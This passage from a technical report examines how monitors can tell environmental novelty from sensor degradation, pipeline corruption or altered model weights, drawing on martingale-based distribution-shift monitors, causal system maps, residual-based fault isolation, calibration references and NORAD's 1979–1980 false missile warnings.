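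Interpreting each signature also requires background knowledge. Persistence distinguishes a dead pixel from a dark object only if the view moves. A satellite sensor pointed at one region may record the same coastline in the same pixels for months. Even when the view moves, ground software that wrongly masks a working pixel would leave the same fixed spot as a dead one.

Sudden onset is even weaker evidence of a fault, because faults can develop gradually and the environment can change quickly. Bartels et al. (2024), who study sensors on structures such as bridges, point out that monitoring equipment often deteriorates gradually while still producing plausible data. Scenes can change within minutes, as at sunrise, but they can also change slowly. Pulsipher, Coutinho and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE-OCC*, warn that a camera-based sensor in an industrial plant may gradually drift into novel conditions.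 The environment can also damage the sensor, as *Comparison on Sensor Fault Detection Techniques for SHM Systems* notes, so a storm and a sensor fault may well occur together.

A signature is a pattern that one cause produces often and the alternatives produce rarely. To use it, engineers need to know what both the fault and its alternatives look like. They can list many sensor faults in advance, but a novel scene is by definition unlike those in the training data. A matching signature can therefore be good evidence for a known fault, but the lack of a match is poor evidence for a novel scene, because the list of faults may be incomplete.

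### A 40% loss of sensor gain

A change in gain shows both the use and the limits of signatures. In the earlier example, an offset of −4 lowered the average reading from 10 to 6 and left the standard deviation at 1. If the sensor instead loses 40% of its gain, every reading is multiplied by 0.6, so the average is again 6 but the standard deviation shrinks to 0.6. Planning for a loss this large is not absurd. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) includes stress tests with faults that shrink a signal to as little as a quarter of its size, though that limit is a testing choice and is not based on records of how often such faults occur.

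The detector from the earlier example would flag 98% of readings after the offset and nearly 100% after the gain loss, so its flags barely differ. From the readings themselves, the best possible rule would choose correctly between offset and gain loss about 62% of the time with a single reading. With 50 independent readings, the difference in spread would make it right more than 99% of the time. Distinguishing the two faults matters because a launch that used to add 5 units to the background still adds 5 after the offset but only 3 after the gain loss.

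This supports the objection, because someone who knows that gain loss shrinks the spread can separate two faults that have the same average. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) similarly distinguishes offset errors from gain errors, and says that readings with an offset still follow the pattern of whatever the sensor is measuring. Knowing how fast a sensor ages can also help. The survey cites a type of chemical sensor whose data sheet limits gain drift to 5% a year. If such a sensor lost 40% of its gain within a month, normal aging would be an unlikely cause.

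Like gain loss, haze that absorbs 40% of the radiation would multiply readings by 0.6, and so would a wrong scale factor in the ground software. The reduced spread is evidence that something multiplied the readings, but the cause could be in the scene, the sensor or the pipeline. A new background that is both dimmer and more uniform would also fit the readings, without any multiplication.

Engineers can go a step further if they know how much of the normal spread is electronic noise. Suppose variation in the scene contributes a standard deviation of 0.8 and noise in the detector contributes 0.6, which together give 1:

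- A weak amplifier after the detector shrinks both, so the standard deviation falls to 0.6.
- Haze shrinks only the variation in the scene. The standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{(0.6\times0.8)^2+0.6^2}\approx0.77$.

With enough readings, their spread would distinguish haze from a weak amplifier. It wouldn't distinguish haze from a film on the optics, because both dim the light before the detector adds its noise. It also wouldn't distinguish a weak amplifier from a wrong scale factor in the software. Each new piece of knowledge rules out some explanations and leaves others. The inference from spread also fails if the scene's own variation has changed, which is fairly likely when the scene is novel.

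This need for a good model of the scene is a familiar obstacle in environmental monitoring. In *Sensor Network Data Faults and Their Detection Using Bayesian Methods*, Ni (2008) attributes the difficulty of identifying faulty data partly to the lack of good models of what the sensors measure. Predicting sensor readings with a simple model had limited success at detecting faults. A more elaborate model worked much better, but it had to be defined carefully for each phenomenon. Developers of missile warning systems could perhaps model clouds and terrain this way, but not a rocket that nobody has seen.

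Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering (2024), in *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?*, separated the effects of the environment from those of the instrument for 12 cheap carbon dioxide sensors in Switzerland. They divided the statistics into the conditions around the sensor and the sensor's response to those conditions, much like the factorization used here. They resampled each month's data to the same range of temperatures and gas concentrations, so any remaining change in error had to come from the sensor's response.

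Without this correction, winter weather distorted the estimate of drift. The largest monthly discrepancy averaged 23 parts per million across the sensors, compared with typical readings of 400 to 500. But the cheap sensors' readings were not enough to make the correction, which also required the true gas concentration from a far more accurate instrument alongside them. Yang and colleagues also did not include humidity in their model, so any effect of humidity counted as instrumental drift. If they had measured and included it, that effect would have been attributed to the environment.

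### False data that look normal

So far, every change has at least altered the inputs. Some faults don't, and then a novelty detector has nothing to respond to.

A change in the scene and a sensor fault can cancel out. Suppose the scene is 4 units dimmer and the sensor has an offset of +4. The readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, as before, so the detector flags the usual 5%. But the classifier from the earlier example reports clear ground where there is cloud, and gets 95% of its labels wrong. Such a cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence unless an automatic correction produced it. For example, software that keeps adjusting the average background to 10 would remove a real change in the scene along with any sensor fault.

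A more plausible case is software that keeps supplying old data. If a ground station resends yesterday's images, each image is genuine and probably ordinary. The classifier would label them as accurately as it did yesterday, but it would miss any launch that happened today. Realistic exercise data, like those behind the false alarm of November 1979, could also look ordinary to a detector whose training data included simulated attacks.

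Faults in individual sensors can be just as hard to notice. *Tureis* (2026), which describes a fault-handling system for smart homes, defines a "stuck-at" fault as a reading that stays constant for longer than expected. That value may lie well within the sensor's normal range, so each reading looks normal on its own. Windmann and colleagues also note that a sensor can have a constant bias, or fall out of time alignment, while its readings still look plausible. They don't have to diagnose faults in their benchmark because they insert the faults themselves and keep the correct answers fixed, but operators of a live system have neither advantage.

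Sequences can reveal some of these faults. Real images contain random noise, so two identical images are strong evidence of a repeat, and a stuck sensor shows no variation. These too are signatures that engineers had to think of beforehand. An attacker could defeat a check for exact repeats by adding fresh noise to an old image.

Relationships between sensors can also help identify the cause. *Feature Shift Detection* (2021) tests whether each sensor's readings have the expected distribution given the other sensors' readings, to find which sensors an attacker has compromised. Suppose two sensors' readings each average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between the readings normally has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If an attacker replaces one sensor's data with independent readings that have the usual average and spread, neither sensor looks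 unusual alone, but the standard deviation of the difference rises to about 1.41.

This too depends on the relationship staying the same when there is no attack. In the paper's tests on real data, natural changes over time made attacks hard to detect. If the attacker replaces both sensors' data together and preserves the relationship, the test can't detect the attack. In the extreme case, false inputs have exactly the same joint distribution as sound ones, over all sensors and all times. No monitor of the inputs can then detect the problem better than chance, by the argument at the start of this section.

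### Which causes inputs alone can separate

A monitor's ability to identify the cause of a high novelty score from inputs alone depends on what its developers already know about the sensor, the software and the scene. For each pair of causes, the table gives examples of knowledge that would distinguish them and of changes that could still not be told apart.

| Possibilities to separate | Inputs alone can separate them if | Changes that remain confused |
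|---|---|---|
| Environmental novelty or sensor degradation | The defect stays in the same pixels while the view moves, and the software treats all pixels correctly | Haze or a film on the optics; a dimmer scene or a sensor offset |
| Environmental novelty or pipeline corruption | The inputs repeat exactly, noise included, and the sensor is known to be sound | A dimmer scene or excess subtraction; a slow rocket or wrong time stamps |
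| Sensor degradation or pipeline corruption | A value exceeds the most that the sensor can report | A sensor offset or excess subtraction; a dead pixel or one that the software masks |
| Sensor offset or loss of gain | The spread of brightness in the scene has not changed | An offset over a more uniform scene or a loss of gain over the usual scene |
| False data that look normal or sound data | The false data repeat old inputs, or break a stable relationship between sensors | False data with the same joint distribution as sound data |
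| Altered weights or an unaltered model | Never, because the inputs are the same | All changes to the weights |

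## Diagnosis by monitoring several points in the chain

A monitor at one point in the chain can show that the data there have changed, and monitors at several points might also show where the change began. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) proposed putting one monitor on a system's inputs and another on its outputs.

The main example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A network estimates from each camera image how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far its heading is off. If the camera wears out, the images get grainier, but the aircraft should stray from the centerline about as much as before, so only the inputs change. At a new airport the images look different, and if the runway is also wider, the aircraft strays further, so both inputs and outputs change. An alert from the input monitor alone would suggest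 a problem with the camera, and alerts from both monitors would suggest a change in the surroundings.

### How the monitors raise an alert

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, developed the method behind both monitors. For each new sample, it works as follows:

1. The monitor pairs the new sample with a randomly chosen old one that it kept out of training.
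2. A small neural network receives the two in shuffled order and guesses which is more recent.
3. A running statistic rises if the guess is right and falls if it is wrong.
4. The new sample joins the "recent" training examples and the network trains a little more, so it can learn to recognize conditions it has never met before.

If nothing has changed, the old and new samples come from the same distribution, and no network can expect to be right more than half the time. A long run of correct guesses is therefore evidence of a change. After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were right, the statistic is

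$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12e\right)^n}.$$

The statistic starts at 1. A right guess multiplies it by $e/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12e)\approx1.46$ and a wrong one by about 0.54. These two factors average to 1, so if the guesses are no better than coin flips, the statistic behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game (a martingale). A gambler who starts with \$1 and stops on reaching \$100 leaves with at most \$1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching \$100 is at most 1%. The monitor raises its alert at 100, which caps the probability of a false alarm at 1% however long it runs. In 300 simulated runs with no change, Luo and colleagues saw two false alerts.

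The 1% cap applies to each monitor separately, so with two monitors the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 2%. Also, an alert counts as false only if nothing has changed. The arrival of winter is a real change, and could set off an alert even if the classifier copes well with snow.

### A single short event

Twelve right guesses in a row bring the statistic to about 95, and a thirteenth takes it past the alert threshold of 100. An alert therefore needs at least 13 samples, or 15 if one guess is wrong. The launch of a single unfamiliar rocket can multiply the statistic by at most 1.46, far too little to trigger an alert on its own.

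Using more images of the same event doesn't solve this, because images from one event are highly correlated. Luo and colleagues therefore used only one of the about 30 images from each trip down the runway, so 13 samples required 13 trips. They designed the monitor to inform decisions about later trips, not to trigger an emergency response during one. A large fleet could gather the samples faster.

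Suppose each track in missile warning counts as one sample. At 6,500 events a month, about nine arrive per hour, so the shortest possible wait for an alert is nearly an hour and a half. That would be quick for detecting a failing sensor, but too slow to help against a single intercontinental missile, which reaches its target in about half an hour.

The monitor can also miss a lasting change that affects only some tracks. With these settings, the statistic tends to grow only if the network guesses right more than about 62% of the time. Even if the network recognized every changed track and guessed at random on the rest, about a quarter of all tracks would have to be changed for the statistic to tend to grow. Factors closer to 1 would let evidence of weaker shifts accumulate, but would delay alerts for strong shifts.

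### Results on a runway and a floating robot

Hindy and colleagues tested the two monitors in a flight simulator. They trained on images from one airport, then either added noise to the images to imitate a degrading sensor or switched to images from John F. Kennedy airport in New York. Over 100 trials, the sensor monitor raised an alert after an average of 14.92 iterations and the environment monitor after 21.73, with one new sample per iteration. An older martingale method took 38.10 and 62.80 iterations, respectively. Each alert matched the change made, and there were no false alarms.

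The alerts came early enough to intervene. Without an intervention, the aircraft left the runway after about 105 steps when Hindy and colleagues made the noise stronger at each step, and after about 85 steps at the new airport. The average of 14.92 is also close to the minimum of 13, which suggests that the network typically made only about one wrong guess before the alert.

A repeat of the test used a real robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and steers by camera towards a docking target. The monitors took 23.45 iterations to detect noise and 18.20 to detect a new environment, here a starting position about a meter away. The noise was again added to the images afterwards, so the test did not cover a camera that had worn out.

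In a further simulator experiment, they built a third monitor specifically for changes in brightness. To do this they ran a separate monitor on each intermediate layer of a ResNet-50 and kept the layer that responded fastest when they halved the brightness of the images. With all three monitors running, the average number of iterations before each alert was:

| What changed | Sensor monitor (images) | Environment monitor (outputs) | Brightness monitor | Right monitor first |
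|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added | 15.51 | 26.15 | No alert | 100% |
| New airport | 22.72 | 16.41 | No alert | 100% |
| Brightness halved | 22.98 | 28.75 | 17.72 | 89% |

In the other 11% of brightness trials, the sensor monitor fired first. The brightness monitor never responded to noise or to the new airport, so a monitor can be quite specific. But it is specific to a property of the image and not to a cause, since dusk, a film on the lens or a scaling error in the software could each halve the brightness.

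### What the order of alerts depends on

These results don't fit the original theory very well. Noise should have left the outputs unchanged, but the output monitor also fired, about 11 iterations after the input monitor. Hindy and colleagues acknowledge that sensor degradation changes the outputs too, and they base their diagnosis on which monitor fires first.

A harmful sensor fault would probably change the network's outputs. The noise eventually drove the aircraft off the runway, which it could only do by changing the network's estimates. The theory is most plausible for faults too mild to affect the estimates much, and diagnosis matters least for those faults.

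The order of alerts also depends on how sensitive each monitor is and how quickly the change develops. Because the noise started weak, the image monitor could detect it before it affected the estimates much. If a camera failed suddenly and both monitors' networks guessed right every time, both statistics would pass 100 on the thirteenth sample, so neither alert would come first.

The new airport was also a convenient choice of environment, because Hindy and colleagues made the simulated aircraft swing more widely there to suit the wider runway, and so built a change in the outputs into the test. If snow fell on the original runway, the images would change but the aircraft might stray no further than before, and anyone applying the theory would wrongly conclude that the camera was at fault. In earlier tests with an input monitor alone, Luo and colleagues got the same alert for nightfall, detected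 after 14.45 iterations, and for a camera knocked askew, detected after 21.8.

A more basic limit is that a network with fixed weights computes its outputs from its inputs, so two causes that produce the same inputs also produce the same outputs. In the earlier cloud example, the classifier would report cloud equally often whether the scene was dimmer or the sensor had an offset, so comparing the two monitors couldn't separate these causes. An output monitor can still help if engineers know something about the scene, for instance that the aircraft's true distance from the centerline varies in the same way at every airport they use, but the diagnosis then depends in large part on that knowledge.

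The tests were also easy in some respects. They included only two or three causes, all chosen in advance, each with its own monitor. The only sensor degradation was simulated Gaussian noise. (The appendix gives this noise a "kernel size" and describes the images as blurred, so it may have been blur.) The tests included no dead pixels, drifting offsets or pipeline faults. If software had started resending old images, the method would have had to attribute the problem to the sensor or the environment, or raise no alert.

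Hindy and colleagues' framework allows monitors on any intermediate result, and a monitor on the sensor's raw signal would fix some of this by adding evidence that the model's inputs don't contain. In the same example, when the ground software subtracts too much, the model's input changes but the raw signal doesn't, so a monitor on the input would fire and one on the raw signal would not. This would be good evidence of a pipeline fault, provided the raw-signal monitor had enough samples and was sensitive enough to detect a shift of that size. It would not distinguish a sensor fault from a change in the scene, since both would affect the raw signal. To tell those apart, operators need something like a stimulus of known value, which the next section covers.

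### Input and output monitors in medicine

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* compares tests on a classifier's outputs with tests on features of the images. When the mix of scanners changed in sets of 250 mammography exams, the output test detected only 25% of the changes, whereas nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%. On this point, the independent evidence agrees with Hindy and colleagues that a change in the sensor shows up mainly in the inputs.

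But when the researchers changed the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, the output test detected less than 5% of the changes, while the best feature tests detected 85% on average with 250 images. This change in the patients, which is a change in the scene, left the same pattern as a change of scanner. The output test did work well for another change in the scene, a change in how common a disease was. To tell new patients from a new scanner, the researchers suggest using records such as the patients' age and sex.

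Another option is to add true labels. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) pairs an input monitor with a monitor of how badly the model's predictions fit the true labels. The second monitor adjusts for mild changes in the inputs, so that these don't cause needless alarms. The paper's example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, the predictions get worse even though the mix of patients' ages hasn't changed. The monitor with labels raises an alarm but the input monitor doesn't, so the diagnosis is concept shift.

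This could detect a new rocket whose tracks look exactly like a common false alarm, which no input monitor can do. But it would show only that concept shift had occurred, not which link in the chain caused it. True labels would also arrive slowly. Each labeled example can multiply the statistic by at most 1.5, so reaching a threshold of 100 takes at least 12 examples. Even a monitor that followed only real launches, at about five a month, would need more than two months to collect them.

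### Causal maps of a system

Engineers who know how a system fits together can trace a change through it. Leest and colleagues proposed in 2025 that engineers record this knowledge in an "ML System Map", a diagram of causes and effects that covers both the software and the part of the world it deals with. If a quantity changes but its direct causes have not, either the process that produces it has changed or the map is missing a cause. A method such as Shapley values can divide the observed change among the processes on the map.

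Their example is a company that sends offers to customers who seem likely to leave. One model estimates the risk of leaving and another ranks the offers. If the rankings shift, the search goes through up to three stages:

1. Find the responsible subsystem. Suppose most of the change comes from the figures for customer activity.
2. Look inside the pipeline that computes those figures. The map includes indicators such as parsing errors and the age of the data. If parsing errors account for the change, the search ends there. If a processing step has changed but no indicator explains why, an engineer has to investigate by hand. If the change was already present in the first data to enter the pipeline, the search moves outside.
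3. Check known influences from outside. A service outage, for instance, might explain why customers were less active.

If no known influence explains the change, the outcome is "cannot determine". The cause could be an undiscovered fault in the software or an outside influence that the map omits.

The "cannot determine" outcome is an advantage over Hindy and colleagues' method, which attributes every alert to one of the causes chosen beforehand. A map for missile warning might include software versions, missing frames, the age of the calibration values, the weather and the position of the sun. It wouldn't include a rocket that nobody has seen before, so "cannot determine" would be the correct result in that case.

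The analysis could easily give the same result for a failing sensor, because the example map links customers' real activity directly to the recorded data, with no sensor in between. It might also wrongly attribute the whole change to the weather if a detector lost gain in the same week that high cloud moved in. Engineers could reduce this risk by adding the sensor to the map, but they would need an independent measurement of its condition.

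The method requires a lot of prior knowledge. Engineers have to draw the map correctly, keep it up to date, and record what happens at every step from incoming data to final decision. Leest and colleagues describe tracing individual records in this way as an open problem. They also list controlled experiments as future work, so the 2025 proposal gives no evidence of how often a map would lead engineers to the right cause.

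### Attributing a loss of accuracy to scanners or experts

Gordaliza and colleagues applied causal attribution to real data in the study of multiple sclerosis scans described earlier. They wanted to know how accurate a model would be if only the scanner had changed, or only the expert who drew the outlines. They had no data with exactly those combinations, so they estimated the accuracy with importance weighting, one of the methods from the music-streaming experiment.

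To calculate the weights for a change of scanner, they trained a network to distinguish images from the old and new centers. If both centers supplied the same number of images and the network gives an old image an 80% chance of being from the new center, that image gets a weight of $0.8/0.2=4$. A separate network, which also receives the outlines, provides the weights for a change of expert. The Shapley calculation then uses the weighted accuracies.

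The method still attributed about a third of the loss to the cause that they had not deliberately changed. Measured by F1 score, the split was 12.8% to 5.8% when the expert changed and 14.2% to 8.4% when the center changed. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that this is partly real, since different experts may have outlined different cases. It might also be error in the method. They recommend tests on synthetic data, where the true shares are known, to find out how accurate the attributions are.

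The method needs a correct causal diagram, enough images to train the networks, and expert outlines from both the old and new settings. A correct diagram is especially important because the calculation can divide the loss only among the causes in the diagram, which here were image acquisition and annotation. If the new center's patients had smaller lesions that were harder to find, the calculation would probably attribute the resulting loss to the scanner.

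Reweighting also works only if the old data include examples like the new ones. A weight of 4 makes a rare kind of image count four times as much, but reweighting cannot add a kind of image that is missing. Archived launches might be enough for a familiar rocket seen through more cloud than usual, but not for a rocket unlike any in the archive.

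## Reference signals, redundant sensors and integrity checks

Haze and a fogged lens can produce the same signal, so a monitor that uses only the data can't distinguish them. Engineers address this by adding a measurement whose correct result they already know, or one that the suspected fault would not affect. Control engineering, the study of how to keep machines such as engines and aircraft operating as intended, has a precise account of when such measurements are enough.

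### Residuals and isolable faults

The basic quantity is the residual, the gap between a measurement $y$ and its expected value $\hat{y}$:

$$r=y-\hat{y}.$$

The residual is ideally zero when nothing is wrong, according to *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019). In the earlier example, where a satellite's average background reading fell from 10 to 6, the residual is −4.

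Jung (2020), in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, calls a residual sensitive to a fault if the fault makes it nonzero. A fault $f_i$ is isolable from a fault $f_j$ if some residual is sensitive to $f_i$ but not to $f_j$. The residual of −4 isolates nothing, because a dimmer scene, a sensor offset and excess subtraction in the ground software all produce it. (A dimmer scene isn't a fault in the usual sense, but the definition works for any cause.)

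This definition is one-sided. Suppose residual $r_1$ responds to causes A and B, and $r_2$ responds only to B. If $r_2$ is nonzero, B has occurred. If only $r_1$ is nonzero, engineers can infer A, but this assumes that B would also have made $r_2$ nonzero. If B occurred but was too small to register in $r_2$, they will wrongly infer A.

Adding a residual can make it possible to isolate faults that the existing residuals cannot. In an example from *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020), which concerns car engines, one residual responds to $f_1$ and $f_u$, and another to $f_2$ and $f_u$. Neither $f_1$ nor $f_2$ can be isolated from $f_u$, because every residual that responds to them also responds to $f_u$. One more residual is enough to isolate all three faults from each other, and by Jung's definition it has to respond to $f_1$ and $f_2$ but not to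 $f_u$.

Engineers record these sensitivities in a table with a row for each residual and a column for each fault. Each column is a fault's signature, and engineers isolate a fault by finding the signature that matches the observed residuals (*Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017)).

Sometimes no processing of the existing measurements can distinguish two causes. For example, comparing the sensor's signal $R$ with the model's input $X^*$ reveals the excess subtraction, but the dimmer scene and the sensor offset both change the pair by $(-4,-4)$, so any formula applied to $R$ and $X^*$ gives the same result for both. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) similarly proves that, in systems that change over time, no linear residual can isolate a fault in the system's current state if the fault's signature overlaps the space of the competing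 signatures. In such cases, the operators need to take a new measurement or put the system into a different state.

### Sources of known brightness

One new measurement is to point the sensor at a source whose brightness is known. Suppose the source should read 8:

- If the scene has dimmed, the source still reads 8.
- If the sensor has an offset of −4, the source reads 4.
- If the ground software subtracts 4 too much, the source reads 8 before the pipeline and 4 after it.

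Jacobsen, Sargent and colleagues, in *Calibration of a helium-cooled infrared spatial radiometer and grating spectrometer*, use a calibration equation with separate terms for dark offset, linearity and responsivity. If both the offset and the gain may have changed, a reading of one reference source can't determine both. A second reading, of cold space, which should be 0, can separate them. It would be −4 after the offset but still 0 after a 40% loss of gain. Two reference levels can still miss a curved response, which matters if launches are much brighter than either reference.

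The most detailed documentation of this practice is for weather satellites. According to NOAA's *Calibration Document*, the infrared channels of the GOES-8 and GOES-9 satellites use views of space and of an onboard blackbody, a surface whose temperature determines how much infrared it emits. NOAA lists space views every 2.2 to 36.6 seconds for the imager, but blackbody views only every 30 minutes. A gain fault could therefore affect up to half an hour of images before the next blackbody view.

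The Midcourse Space Experiment, which the US Ballistic Missile Defense Organization sponsored, used a wider range of references. *MSX Reference Objects* (Burdick, Chalupa and colleagues, 1996) describes calibrating the satellite's infrared telescope with internal sources, stars and coated metal spheres 2 centimeters across. The satellite carried five of the spheres, designed to be ejected at about 14 meters per second. Each sphere gets fainter as it moves away, so it tests the telescope across its whole range of brightness.

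Another limit is that nobody knows a reference's brightness exactly. The emissivity of the spheres' coating, for instance, was 0.95 ± 0.02. If a source that should read 8 were uncertain by 2%, any reading from 7.84 to 8.16 could be correct. A drift of 0.1 might therefore not come from the sensor, though a drop to 4 would be unmistakable.

Stars are inexpensive reference signals for satellite sensors because they are already in place and operators can observe them repeatedly. *Absolute Radiometric Calibration of an On-Orbit Infrared Sensor Using Stars* (Donofrio, 1996) describes the calibration of an unnamed satellite sensor normally used to find targets against the warm Earth. Launch schedules had left little time to calibrate it on the ground, and its users assumed that every detector element responded identically. Donofrio tested this assumption with slow scans in which each star crossed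 the sensor's whole 16-by-16 grid of elements, giving about 15 measurements per element on each pass. He then compared the readings with predictions from each star's known spectrum. The method needs stars that are bright, steady, well studied and within view, and only four of the eight initial candidates became primary references.

Operators can also shine a laser at the satellite from the ground. *Calibration of on-orbit IR sensors by off-board illumination of neighboring satellites* (2009) describes this as typical for non-imaging infrared sensors in orbit, and is probably as close as public documents come to describing missile-warning practice. But the beam passes through the atmosphere, so either haze or a faulty sensor could cause a weak reading. Starlight avoids this problem because it reaches the satellite without passing through the atmosphere.

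Repeated readings help detect slow drift. Jung describes a running total that adds each residual, subtracts a small allowance, and never falls below zero. Suppose the source reads 0.3 too low on average, with random noise of 0.2. An alarm set to trigger when a single residual reaches 0.6 would miss most of these readings. With an allowance of 0.15, the running total grows by about 0.15 per reading and passes 1.5 after about ten readings.

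### When the reference reads correctly but the scene does not

A reference signal tests only the parts of the sensor it passes through. If an internal source sits behind the front mirror, a film on that mirror dims the scene but not the source. The source still gives its expected reading, so the operators wrongly conclude that the scene itself has dimmed. Using a star as the reference would reveal the film, because starlight passes through it too.

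Even a reference signal that passes through all the optics may not pass through them in the same way as light from the scene. NOAA had to revise the GOES calibration equations because the emissivity of the scan mirror varied. Landsat 8, a satellite that maps the Earth's surface, had a more serious problem with its thermal sensor. Measurements made independently of the satellite revealed an error that varied over time, which *Radiometric Calibration Methodology of the Landsat 8 Thermal Infrared Sensor* attributes to stray light rather than the calibration process. According to NASA, the error was as large as 8 kelvin in one band. Because the stray light came from outside the field of view, a warm region next to the target could make the target look warmer, and an operator might easily have mistaken this for a real change in the scene.

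The environment can also disturb the reference. NOAA's Office of Systems Development describes an error in GOES blackbody calibration that occurred around local midnight at certain times of year and shifted measurements by up to about 1 kelvin for a scene at 300 kelvin. Stray heat from the satellite's own sunshields was a suspected cause. In such a case the detector works properly but the reference is wrong, so correcting the data to match the reference introduces an error. NOAA was able to devise a correction because the error recurred on a predictable schedule.

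### A second sensor on the same scene

If a second, healthy sensor views the same background, it reads 6 when the scene has dimmed and 10 when only the first sensor has drifted. Agreement between the sensors therefore suggests that the scene has changed, while disagreement shows that at least one measurement is wrong, but not which one.

In *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues use this kind of check in a simulated factory where robots work near people. Cameras and radio tags both estimate each person's position. If the estimates have differed by more than 5 centimeters at any time in the last half second, the system treats them as inconsistent and stops any robot that the person could have reached by moving at top speed from the last position on which the two agreed. It does this without deciding which sensor is wrong.

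From 1,000 simulated runs, Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that, with at least 95% probability, if the estimates are consistent, the reported position is within 80 centimeters of the true one. This guarantee applies to runs like the simulated ones, so it wouldn't cover a new fault that shifted both estimates one meter in the same direction.

When two sensors disagree, a third can identify the faulty one by majority, provided that at most one of the three is faulty. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) generalizes this with $t$-diagnosability, an idea from the study of multiprocessor computers. A system is $t$-diagnosable if its tests always identify every faulty part when no more than $t$ are faulty. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) explains that this requires different sets of faults to produce different patterns of test results.

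This rule easily breaks down when two of three sensors fail together. Readings of 6, 10 and 10 suggest that the first sensor has an offset of −4, but they could also mean that the scene has dimmed to 6 and the other two sensors share ground software that adds 4 by mistake. Sensors can also share a design flaw, a wrongly calibrated reference or a power supply, and a solar storm can disturb several satellites at once. Agreement between two satellites of the same type is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ones.

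American missile warning reduces this problem by using different kinds of sensor. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, call the combination of infrared satellites and ground radars "dual phenomenology" and an important cross-check on ambiguous data. The satellites detect the heat of a burning motor and the radars track the missile itself, so few faults would affect both in the same way.

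A drawback of using different types of sensors is that they can disagree even when they are all working. Radar detects an intercontinental missile several minutes after the satellites do, so the lack of an early radar detection proves little. Radar might also pick up a new rocket whose exhaust is too cool for the satellites to detect. The disagreement would then come from something new in the environment, but an operator who trusted the cross-check too much would look for a broken satellite.

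### Test patterns and data checks

Engineers can test the pipeline separately by injecting a known signal after the sensor. If the software subtracts 4 too much, a signal that should come out as 8 comes out as 4, whatever the state of the scene or the optics. The GOES imager has a built-in staircase of known electronic levels that checks its amplifiers and data stream in this way.

In June 1980, operators located a fault in the missile-warning pipeline by comparing data from two points along it. The satellites and some of the radars sent their data directly to four command posts, including the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. NORAD, the North American warning headquarters, also sent the other posts a processed version. On June 3, the processed version at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. The direct feeds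 showed none. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers in the processed version followed no logical sequence and differed between command posts. Within minutes, all the posts concluded that the processed data were false.

Investigators traced the error to a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with the missile counts set to zero, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blames insufficient checks on outgoing messages. NORAD then added software to trace each message through its preparation and a display of what the other posts were receiving. It also switched to test messages with no missile counts. This prevents a corrupted test from looking like an attack, but the tests no longer check whether missile counts are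 sent correctly.

NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, a short checksum that travels with the data. GOES uses one too, with 16 bits per block of data (NOAA). A 16-bit check would miss random corruption about once in 65,536 cases. But a checksum can detect only corruption that occurs after the sender computes it. If the chip had changed a zero to a 2 before that point, the checksum would have matched the wrong number. A checksum would also miss the excess subtraction in the running example, because the software computes a wrong value and transmits it intact. A record of which calibration table the software used might reveal that fault.

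Timestamps can expose old or delayed data, unless the software gives old images new timestamps. Records of origin can expose false data that look authentic. The exercise data behind NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 could have been intact, recent and realistic. A label would have identified them as exercise data if every later step had preserved it. NORAD instead moved its software testing to a separate facility, which GAO says cost \$16 million.

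A digital signature can strengthen a record of origin by showing that the holder of a secret key approved the data, but it doesn't show that the data are true. An attacker who controls a satellite's computer can sign false images, and a satellite that is working properly will sign a genuine image of a decoy.

### Changing the exposure or the pointing

Operators can also change something deliberately and compare the response with the one they expect. Suppose readings are proportional to exposure time apart from any fixed offset, and the operators double the exposure:

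- A scene that has dimmed to 6 now reads 12.
- A scene of 10 with a sensor offset of −4 goes from 6 to $2\times10-4=16$.
- A scene of 10 with excess subtraction in the software also reads 16.

Doubling the exposure distinguishes the dimmer scene from both offsets, but it can't distinguish the two offsets from each other. It also can't distinguish a dimmer scene from a sensor that has lost 40% of its gain, because the reading doubles from 6 to 12 in both cases. The test works only if the scene stays the same and the brighter image doesn't saturate the detector.

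Pointing the satellite at a different region can help distinguish a film on the sensor from haze in the air. If readings over a clear region of known brightness are also 40% too low, haze over the original region is not the cause, though the fault could still be in the sensor or the software. For Landsat 8, engineers scanned the area around the Moon to map the directions from which stray light arrived, according to *Pre-Launch Stray Light Characterization of the Landsat 9 Thermal Infrared Sensor (TIRS-2)*. Moonlight appeared in the data before the Moon entered the field of view, an effect that ordinary images of the Earth could not have shown as clearly. Engineers changed the sensor's design for the next satellite, Landsat 9.

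NORAD used the same approach after June 3, 1980, by running its computers in the same configuration until the error came back on June 6. This helped to locate the chip, but the Strategic Air Command received another false warning and bomber crews started their engines again. Investigators can't always reproduce a fault, and they never replicated the exact failure of November 1979. Running such experiments on a separate copy of a live warning system would clearly be safer, though the copy may lack the faulty part.

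### The tests and the causes

The table shows which causes each test can respond to. "Yes" means the test detects at least some faults of that kind.

| Test | Environmental novelty | Sensor degradation | Pipeline corruption | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
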